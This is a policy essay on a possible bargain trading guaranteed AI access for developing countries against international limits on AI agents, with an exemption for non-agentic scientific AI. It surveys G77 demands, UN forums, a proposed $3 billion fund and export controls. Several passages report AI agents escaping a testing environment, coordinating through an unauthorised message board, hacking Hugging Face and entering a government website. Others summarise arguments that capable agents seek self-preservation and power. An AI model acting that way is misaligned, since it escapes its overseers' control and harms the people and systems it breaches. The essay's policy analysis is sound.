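# AI benefit-sharing for developing countries and a scientific-AI exemption in exchange for limits on AI agents

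## The demands, the proposed limits and the exchange between them

AI benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to spread access to the economic and social benefits of artificial intelligence across borders. Its main advocates at the United Nations are developing countries, which ask for computing power, skills, finance and a part in writing the rules. A different group, many of them AI researchers, wants limits on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by planning and acting with little human direction. Some of these researchers think AI without agency could deliver much of what people hope for from AI, especially in science and medicine.

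A bargain could address both concerns. Governments would agree to slow, cap or ban the development of highly capable agents, with a scientific-AI exemption for non-agentic scientific AI, as defined in the rules. Developing countries would support the limits in return for guaranteed access to the exempt AI. Many of them suspect that any limit on AI would protect the countries and companies already ahead, so the guarantee would have to be worth something to them. Its value will vary because these countries differ greatly.

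### A bloc of 134 unlike states

Developing countries negotiate at the UN mainly through the Group of 77 and China, or G77. Seventy-seven states founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, and it now has 134 members. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), its foreign ministers claim to represent two thirds of the world's nations and people. allAfrica's *Rwanda*, an opinion article on that country's turn in the chair in 2027, argues that the group is strong on development, debt, trade and climate finance, but that its chair has no say over war and peace. This makes the G77 an awkward fit for the bargain, because its influence is over access to AI, while the case for limiting agents is mostly about security.

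The members start from very different places on AI. The United Arab Emirates has had a minister for AI since 2017, runs an AI university and has its own family of models, Falcon, as its delegation pointed out in WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). India chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in 2026. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that the BRICS parliaments, meeting in New Delhi that October, asked for both equitable access to AI and "resilient national technological ecosystems" in the same statement. A country with that ambition wants to build AI as well as receive it. The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, have more basic worries. Zambia, one of them, complained in November 2026 that nobody had secured funding for such countries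 to participate meaningfully in the UN's next big meeting on AI.

Zambia made the complaint during a vote that divided the bloc. On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role as a place for discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists India, Brazil, Egypt, Qatar and China among those in favour. Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted against. Even if all 79 votes in favour came from the G77, 55 of its 134 members did not vote for the draft. This is limited evidence of how loosely the bloc holds together, since several opponents, including Canada, said they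 objected mainly to the procedure. The plenary was to take up the draft in December.

### The UN's machinery for AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and in 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to cooperate on digital technology and AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces this sequence. The Assembly opened the Dialogue in New York in September 2025. A day earlier, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN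 Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented its first report there. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a debate on AI (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). The Assembly's president has appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

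Neither body can yet write binding limits. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both, told Stokel-Walker that member states can review their mandates only in 2027 or 2028, and that only then might the bodies begin to work on norms. In the meantime, any state may bring a resolution to the Assembly. The bargain therefore has a forum that includes nearly everyone but cannot yet conclude it.

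There is at least clear interest in AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 135 leaders for the whole week.

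### Agents, scientific AI and Scientist AI

A health ministry worried about malaria could give rainfall records and case counts to an AI system that estimates the chance of an outbreak in each district and explains the estimate. Officials would then decide where to send bed nets. This system is non-agentic because it answers, predicts or explains, and leaves the decisions and actions to people. The ministry could also give a system a budget, access to its computers and the goal of keeping cases below some number. That system would be an agent, because it would draw up a plan, place orders, write to clinics and change course when something failed. Both systems might contain the same information about malaria, but they differ in who chooses the steps and who takes them.

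Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that AI developers have pursued intelligence and agency together out of habit, by copying human minds, and could separate them. They argue that agents are dangerous because nobody yet knows how to specify an agent's goal so that it rules out unwanted behaviour, and because almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather power, since both help with nearly everything else. In place of agents, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities attached. The non-profit LawZero is pursuing the design. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author, is a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

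*Scientific AI* and Scientist AI are easily confused. *Scientific AI* covers all the AI tools that people use for research and prediction, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins or next week's weather, and many of these exist and work. Scientist AI is one research programme for a general system that nobody has yet built at the scale its proposers have in mind. Some scientific AI tools are also agents, such as systems that plan and run their own laboratory experiments, and an exemption for "scientific AI" would cover them unless it defined the term further.

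Bengio and his co-authors also do not call for eliminating agents. They foresee Scientist AI serving, among other uses, as a guardrail that would check an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones, so that people could use agents more safely.

### Why limits are now under discussion

For years, concern about AI agents rested mainly on argument and laboratory tests. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of a brief the UN's Scientific Panel issued just as the General Assembly opened. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model, which faced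 fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached files that were not public.

Company heads began to call for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker observes that they added few details.

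France then brought the matter to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, in what the Center on International Cooperation calls the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three threats. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he asked for a common incident-reporting system and for international agreements promoting technical solutions that make AI safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he called for licensing of frontier AI. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to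 make biological weapons. These proposals are all milder than a cap on agents. Licensing, for example, would let a company keep building agents once it had satisfied the licensor.

The two governments whose consent matters most gave very different replies. Kratsios, now the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress "is not a reason to pause its further development", and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking a technological monopoly, praised open-source AI and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Both replies are in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Fu plainly aimed his reply at developing countries, and promised them access without asking them to support limits on agents.

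President Trump had told the Assembly the day before that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". His government was nonetheless discussing with Beijing a system for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. After the two presidents met on 24 September, Xi Jinping said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

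The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, also told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). Two months later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres urged states to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports both requests.

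Berliner Zeitung reports that Mottley also said yes when asked whether a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government needed an emergency switch for the AI it buys. Her answers show that some developing countries have reasons to care about agents even if they aren't paid to, because they would suffer accidents caused by systems they didn't build.

### What a pause would cost poor countries

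One argument against any limit on AI is opportunity cost. AI is expected to cure diseases and raise incomes. If a limit delays those gains by some years, the people who die or stay poor in those years count against it, just as the people it protects count in its favor. The American government's version of the argument is mostly about economic growth and keeping its lead over China.

For a poor country the argument takes another form, and I think a stronger one could hardly be made against a general pause.

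People in developing countries start with fewer doctors and less money, so a diagnostic tool or a better harvest forecast helps them more than it would help people in a rich country, and they lose more with each year of delay. A pause would also let rich countries keep the AI they already have, while countries that have hardly begun to use AI would be left with almost none.

The size of the loss is hard to judge because estimates of AI's benefits differ so widely. The Straits Times reports that the World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, while the International Monetary Fund said in July that it could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next ten years. Spread evenly, the Fund's estimate comes to roughly 0.4% a year, so delaying the whole gain by two years would leave the region's output less than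 1% lower at the end of the decade. The same delay would be disastrous if the Bank is right.

Both institutions' claims are conditional. The Bank's depends on countries acting quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and the Fund's holds only "under the right circumstances". Where a clinic has no reliable power, a limit on frontier agents in California does its patients little harm this year, and a free model does not help them much either. The argument also assumes that the gains would reach poor countries if nobody imposed limits, which their governments doubt, and it leaves out the harm that an AI catastrophe would do to those countries.

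### The exchange in outline

The exchange is meant to answer this objection. It is based on the view that a general pause would harm poor countries too much, and it aims to prevent most of that harm. The exemption would leave AI for health, farming and weather unrestricted, on the assumption that such work seldom needs a highly capable agent. Guaranteed access would address the doubt about who gains, with states that have advanced AI committing to supply models, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI), training and money. In return, developing countries would vote for the limits, apply them at home and refuse to host developers who wanted to escape them.

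No government, company or researcher appears to have proposed this whole exchange. Bengio and his co-authors hope that policymakers will favour non-agentic AI, but their argument is about which systems to build and would still have to be turned into a treaty clause. The proposal to give developing countries access comes from the UN debate, where Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity building with initial pledges of about $3 billion. He has come nearest to combining limits with access. In his September speech to the Assembly, he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development and insisted that developing countries must share in the benefits, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports. The requests at Bridgetown also covered both. Neither the speech nor the Bridgetown requests made one conditional on the other or included an exemption for scientific AI.

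Combining the proposals creates difficulties that the separate proposals do not have. Inspectors would need to distinguish exempt systems from limited ones, even though a few lines of software can connect a predictive model to tools that take actions. The exempt AI would have to be what developing countries want, but a protein model would not give them a role in writing the rules. They would also have to believe that the promised benefits would arrive. Berliner Zeitung found no donors named for Guterres's fund and no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing to the Bridgetown appeal.

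Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes are in the hands of a few companies and the few governments that host them. If she is right, the two AI powers would get 134 votes from the exchange, which could make limits on agents more legitimate and harder to evade but could not put those limits in place.

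## What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77 made much the same requests in six joint statements on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance between September 2025 and July 2026, although its members have split three ways over a Russian resolution. The last statement, which Uruguay delivered as the Group's 2026 chair at the first full Dialogue in Geneva, gives the clearest account of how the Group sees AI.

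### AI as a development issue

In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", which puts economic and social progress ahead of security as the reason to cooperate. The Group expected AI to improve public services, strengthen schools and health systems, raise farm productivity and help countries cope with climate change. It said these benefits would not come automatically, and that developing countries would need infrastructure, skills, money, technology and "policy space", the UN term for a government's freedom to choose its own laws and economic strategy.

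The Group expects the next divide between countries to be about "the capacity to shape technology", which it describes as the ability to develop AI, govern it, adapt it to national conditions and make sure it serves development. For example, a foreign company might give a government a free chatbot that answers farmers' questions about crop diseases. The chatbot may give poor advice in the farmers' language or recommend a pesticide that no local shop sells. To fix such problems, the government needs staff who can spot them, local data to correct the model, computers to retrain it and the legal right to change it. The Group is asking for these things as well as access to tools like the chatbot.

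Language is one example of the problem. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a brief on capacity building that the UN's Scientific Panel released on 22 November 2026. AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member at the University of Pretoria, said that more than 1,000 languages already have the basis to catch up, according to Berliner Zeitung. The Group wants people in developing countries to be able to do the work that remains.

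The Group proposed four areas for action. It wanted capacity building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations instead of isolated training courses. It wanted finance to be an integral part of AI governance. It wanted the Dialogue to produce practical work by arranging partnerships and technical cooperation. Finally, it wanted the UN's agencies to coordinate, with the Scientific Panel supplying evidence, governments giving political direction and the agencies running projects based on both.

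Better coordination and a more practical Dialogue would cost little. Capacity building would be the main expense, but the Group asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options", which would not require any state to pay.

The Group also said it would judge success by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It did not say how many countries, how much money or by what date. Anyone offering access to AI in exchange for the Group's support would have to negotiate those terms first.

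El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs' own summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
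- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The summary includes the Group's main point about capacity, but the co-chairs weakened its request on finance to a general need for investment, without a fund. They also called the UN "a distinctive convening platform", while the Group had wanted the Dialogue to become the UN's principal platform for AI. None of the four areas concerns limits on advanced AI. The summary is not binding, because it records what two ambassadors heard and the participants did not negotiate it.

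### How the demands developed

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on AI, a US draft on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese draft on capacity building on 1 July. In the Chinese draft, which the United States supported, the Assembly encouraged states to help developing countries gain AI skills and infrastructure, and called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. The resolution covered only non-military AI. It set up no fund and did not require states to transfer anything, which helps to explain why it passed without a vote.

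In its later statements, the Group largely tried to turn that general goodwill into specific requests. When the Assembly opened the Dialogue in September 2025, the Group of 77 (2025), then chaired by Iraq, asked for capacity building, affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. It also named "technological autonomy" as a goal. In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) said that developing countries should be able to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities", and asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". That wording puts the duty mainly on developed countries, so China, which negotiates alongside the Group as a developing country, would owe less than its strength in AI might suggest.

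By April, diplomats were arguing over the Dialogue's agenda. The Group of 77 (2026) complained that the draft programme left out the proposed Global Fund on AI, and asked for practical discussions of AI in agriculture, education and health. It wanted time to discuss the environmental cost of data centres and the minerals that AI hardware requires, many of which come from developing countries. It also raised "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority. Because many of its delegations are small, the Group asked for travel support and no overlapping sessions. A mission with two or three diplomats to cover the whole UN may miss discussions of the rules when sessions overlap.

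The most concrete demands about technology came in May, at preparatory sessions in New York. On 8 May the Group of 77 (2026) asked for better access to data, computing resources and foundational models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). It wanted access to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" and capacity building to follow each country's own priorities. It also said that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI, and objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology. On 13 May the Group of 77 (2026) asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", meaning easier terms than the market offers.

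Over eight months, the Group moved from broad headings towards the specifics of models, chips and prices. The Geneva statement then dropped some of the tougher demands, and does not mention concessional terms, sanctions or restricted technology. The Group may have kept its bargaining positions for the preparatory sessions and its common ground for the ministers. Either way, its most demanding texts are from May, and they are a better guide than the Geneva statement to what it would ask for in a negotiation.

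### Beyond the joint statements

Other bodies and single governments can go further than a statement that 134 states must all accept. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank run by developing countries from Geneva, also addressed the July meeting. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre proposed that countries treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, control how others mine their national data and benefit fairly from its use. It also called for more open-source AI, whose code or trained models anyone may use and adapt, so that no country gets locked in to one supplier. Like the Group, it doubted that access alone is enough, arguing that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

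The South Centre and the Group differ most over obligation. The South Centre wants states to mandate knowledge sharing and technology transfer, and to produce "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". The Group asks for technology transfer without saying who could compel it, and for voluntary finance. Exchanging benefits for limits would require guaranteed access, which is closer to the South Centre's position. But companies own most AI technology, so a government that promised to transfer it would have to buy it or force its owners to share it.

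The African Union, almost all of whose members belong to the G77, also puts development first. In July 2024, its Executive Council endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy whose priority sectors include agriculture, health and education.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects requests that national leaders made at the General Assembly in September 2026. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed the capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked AI to minerals, asking for more of them to be processed in Africa and for an African role in setting the rules. For these two countries,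 benefit-sharing includes a larger share of the industry that supplies AI, which free software would not provide.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke from a stronger position. He defended each nation's right to develop its own models and said that AI would form part of India's partnerships with the "global South". Barbados has little prospect of building frontier AI, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants control over what it buys. She would make the emergency switch she favours "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. She also wants every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua.

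Nearly every account of what AI is for includes health and farming. The Group mentions both, as does Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, who told the Assembly that AI could transform healthcare, education and agriculture. The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026) reports that Guterres has listed health, education, food security and preparation for climate change as uses for AI. Almost nobody names a particular tool. A minister who wants AI for clinics may mean a model that reads X-rays or an agent that schedules appointments and orders drugs, and only the X-ray model would clearly fall within a scientific-AI exemption.

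### Seven demands and what would meet them

The requests fall into seven kinds. The Group and its allies seldom set a measurable standard, so the tests in the last column are inferred from their wording.

| Demand | Who asks, and where | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Group of 77, Geneva, July 2026; South Centre, same meeting; Bangladesh, General Assembly, September 2026 | Universities, regulators and public agencies with trained staff who can adapt and test AI, and funding that outlasts a single course |
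| Compute | Group of 77, New York, 8 May 2026; participants at the Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | A basic amount of computing time for every country at a price it can pay, with the electricity and connections to use it |
| Data | Group of 77, New York, 8 May 2026; South Centre, Geneva | Good datasets in local languages, national control over who uses a country's data, and a share in the gains |
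| Finance | Group of 77, New York, April 2026, and again in Geneva; DR Congo, General Assembly | A fund with money paid in, predictable from year to year and open to the poorest states |
| Technology transfer | Group of 77, New York, 13 May 2026; South Centre, Geneva; Bangladesh, General Assembly | Models and know-how on better than market terms, with the right to modify them |
| Policy space | Group of 77, New York, 13 May 2026; India, General Assembly | Help that does not depend on copying another state's rules, and freedom to build national models |
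| A say in the rules | Group of 77, New York, 13 May 2026; South Africa and Barbados, General Assembly; South Centre, Geneva | Seats where states and experts write standards and safety tests, and the means for small delegations to use them |

Money could meet much of the requests for skills, compute and finance. Policy space and a say in the rules need little money, but they require powerful states to give up some control. The request for policy space would also partly conflict with the exchange, because a government that joined would give up some of the freedom that the Group asks for.

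### The proposed $3 billion fund

The fund is the only demand with a price. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building that took into account his advisory body's recommendation of a Global Fund on AI. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* quotes the request. Secretary-General Guterres responded with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly that compares the need for finance with the supply and presents options. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The UN now lists its milestone for this work as completed, but the milestone was only to submit the report.

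At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He described the target as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, but did not present it as a yearly budget.

Three billion dollars, shared equally among the Group's 134 members, comes to about $22 million each. If an advanced AI chip costs $30,000, that would buy roughly 750 chips, before paying for a building, electricity or staff, while frontier developers train models on many thousands. Shared regional pools of chips, which participants at Bridgetown proposed, are therefore more sensible than 134 national centres. The money would go further on training people and collecting data, where a few million dollars could support a university department or a set of recordings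 in a neglected language for years. A fund of this size could help countries use and adapt AI, but it could not make many of them producers of it.

The proposed Global AI Fund has advanced slowly. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* also reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed network to share expertise on capacity building. By 23 November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), while the fund was still a proposal.

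Before the Bridgetown summit, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said to expect calls to action and pledges, Global Issues reported. The hosts' final declaration urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more, but Berliner Zeitung found no firm financial commitment in it. Guterres, who has argued for the fund more than anyone else, leaves office at the end of December. His successor will inherit the fund's target and list of uses. The next obvious occasion for governments to offer money is the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

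### Safety, and the silence on limits

In Geneva the Group recognised the importance of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and called transparency, accountability and human oversight essential. The Group of 77 had been more specific on 13 May, when it asked for "meaningful human oversight" where AI directly affects people's rights and well-being, and for technology companies to be accountable under national and international law. On 8 May it had said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks".

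In that last sentence, the Group was talking mainly about dangers other than those posed by agents. The passage is about bias, opaque systems, surveillance and manipulation, and the safeguards that follow are against discrimination, exclusion and "other potential harms". Human oversight, likewise, could mean an official reviewing an automated decision to refuse someone a pension. Negotiators who support limits on agents could read the texts broadly enough to cover an agent that escapes from its developer, but the Group has not adopted such a reading in these texts.

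None of the six statements mentions frontier AI, AI agents or any limit on developing either, so the Group has not opposed such limits in them. This omission may be weak evidence of its members' present views, because the last statement dates from 6–7 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and changed the debate.

The Group does attach a condition to safety rules. In May it said that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside concrete efforts to close technological divides, and in Geneva it said that safety principles must come with support so that all countries can apply them. The need for support is clear. Global Issues reported that Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber and similar incidents, while low-income countries have six. But help with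 applying safety rules is different from benefits offered in exchange for accepting a cap on agents, and a state might want the help for its own protection and still reject the cap.

Since the summer, individual governments have had to take positions on advanced AI, and those positions differ. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards for frontier models. By 20 November, 32 states had signed it, so more than 100 of the Group's members had not. Nigeria's Shettima told the Assembly that his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. This comes close to inviting in the developers whom the exchange would ask developing countries to turn away. Mottley,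 by contrast, would make laboratories pay for what their agents do.

Pakistan took a position between them. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His position leaves the most room for a bargain of all these, because he objected to a few countries or companies controlling access to AI once development had slowed.

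## The case that limits protect those already ahead

When Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council about "gatekeeping", he put into one word an argument that other governments and campaigners have made in pieces. None of them seems to have set it out in full. Assembled from their statements, in the form that is hardest to answer, it goes like this:

1. A few companies in two countries control the most capable AI.
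2. A limit on further development would hold every country near the position it had when the limit began.
3. The countries ahead would write the rules and decide whom to trust with exceptions.
4. Those countries have controlled technology before, and they sorted buyers by rank and alliance.
5. A pause would therefore turn a lag that poorer countries might have closed into lasting dependence.

Few people dispute that control of AI is concentrated. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports that two civil-society coalitions, with 45 and 26 member organisations, claimed in July 2026 that American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. When Guterres opened the Geneva Dialogue that month, he said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to Dawn's *Don't let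 AI shape humanity's future*.

There is also good evidence that the countries and companies leading in AI would write the rules. Amodei proposed that leading technology companies and governments coordinate the slowdown. Guterres, asked about such ideas, said that the countries with the most advanced AI should make contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails, though he wanted everybody on board at any later summit (Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*). Starting with the leaders is sensible because they have the systems and most of the people who understand them, but other states would then join a negotiation whose main terms the leaders had already settled.

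The same goes for testing. The foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove with the United States and the leading labs" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That closeness probably makes the institute better at its job. But a minister in Lagos could reasonably ask who would hear her appeal if such an institute judged a Nigerian system unsafe.

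### Controls by rank and alliance

The clearest example of sorting countries by alliance is the US diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It governed exports of advanced AI chips and of the trained parameters of the most capable closed models.

The department put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, among them China and Russia, could buy virtually none. Every other country faced a ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, with more for governments that signed agreements with Washington and for companies that met American security standards. None of the eighteen belonged to the G77. India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Argentina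 were all subject to the ceiling.

The ceiling would have changed little for most poor countries, since 50,000 chips is far more than they were likely to buy and the department did not count small orders. India had more to lose because it wants to build large models of its own. The ranking itself caused much of the offence. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The rule hardly took effect, but other governments can still see from it how a leading state might share out AI when it is worried about security, and how quickly a new president can change the terms.

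Companies also restrict access. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities and limited full use of those capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had good reason, because a model that finds software weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But people protecting a power grid in a country without testers must then use weaker tools against attackers who may have better ones. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July, when it turned to a less restricted Chinese model to defend itself. OpenAI chose the testers, and no international rule required it to consider which countries they came from.

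The complaint is much older than AI. Since the 1970s, groups of supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have agreed among themselves which technologies with both civilian and military uses to withhold, and from whom. States outside the groups have argued at the UN that this infringes their right to peaceful uses of technology. A deal from the late 1980s resembles the present proposal in that it gave India a scientific exemption. The United States declined to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, but sold it a less powerful one for weather forecasting, under safeguards against nuclear and missile work. India also set up a centre to build its own supercomputers, and the centre produced its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

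China took the wider dispute to the General Assembly in 2021, with a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses. The Assembly passed it with fewer than half its members in favour and more than fifty, mostly Western states, against. Opponents thought it would weaken the controls that keep weapons from spreading. Pakistan has supported the Chinese position. In its *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, which appears to date from 2023, Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva asked states to guarantee the right to peaceful uses "without any undue restrictions".

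The disagreement is mostly about the word "undue", since Pakistan also wants rules on dual-use technology, provided that states negotiate them at the UN. In November 2026, its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become ways to block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

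India, once a main target of the supplier groups, joined three of them between 2016 and 2018, which complicates the complaint. Countries that grow strong enough can join, but that is little comfort to countries with no prospect of becoming that strong.

### Four governments with different reasons

Nigeria, Pakistan, India and Argentina all spoke against some form of restriction in September 2026. Their positions differ, however, and an offer that satisfied one of them could fail to satisfy another.

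Nigeria's concern is growth. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's address on 24 September, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He then listed Nigeria's investments in broadband, research institutions and technology businesses, and invited the world to work with the country's young people. This passage of the speech does not mention frontier models, agents or a pause (allAfrica, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026), so Shettima was rejecting general anxiety about AI more than a specific proposal.

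His knife comparison suits a model that reads X-rays, because a doctor decides what to do with the reading, but it doesn't suit an agent, which chooses its own steps. Guterres had told the Geneva meeting that AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction". Nigeria's argument therefore supports the scientific AI that an exemption would protect, but does much less to defend agents. Nigeria might be persuaded by evidence that its hospitals, farms and young companies could carry on under the limits. This would be hardest to show for the companies, since many of them will want to build or sell agents.

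The same address suggests that time to adjust and a claim to funding might also help. Nigeria has accepted a global limit on those terms before. It has committed to net-zero emissions by 2060, with gas as a transitional fuel, and it wants climate finance on the basis of "equity and shared responsibility rather than charity".

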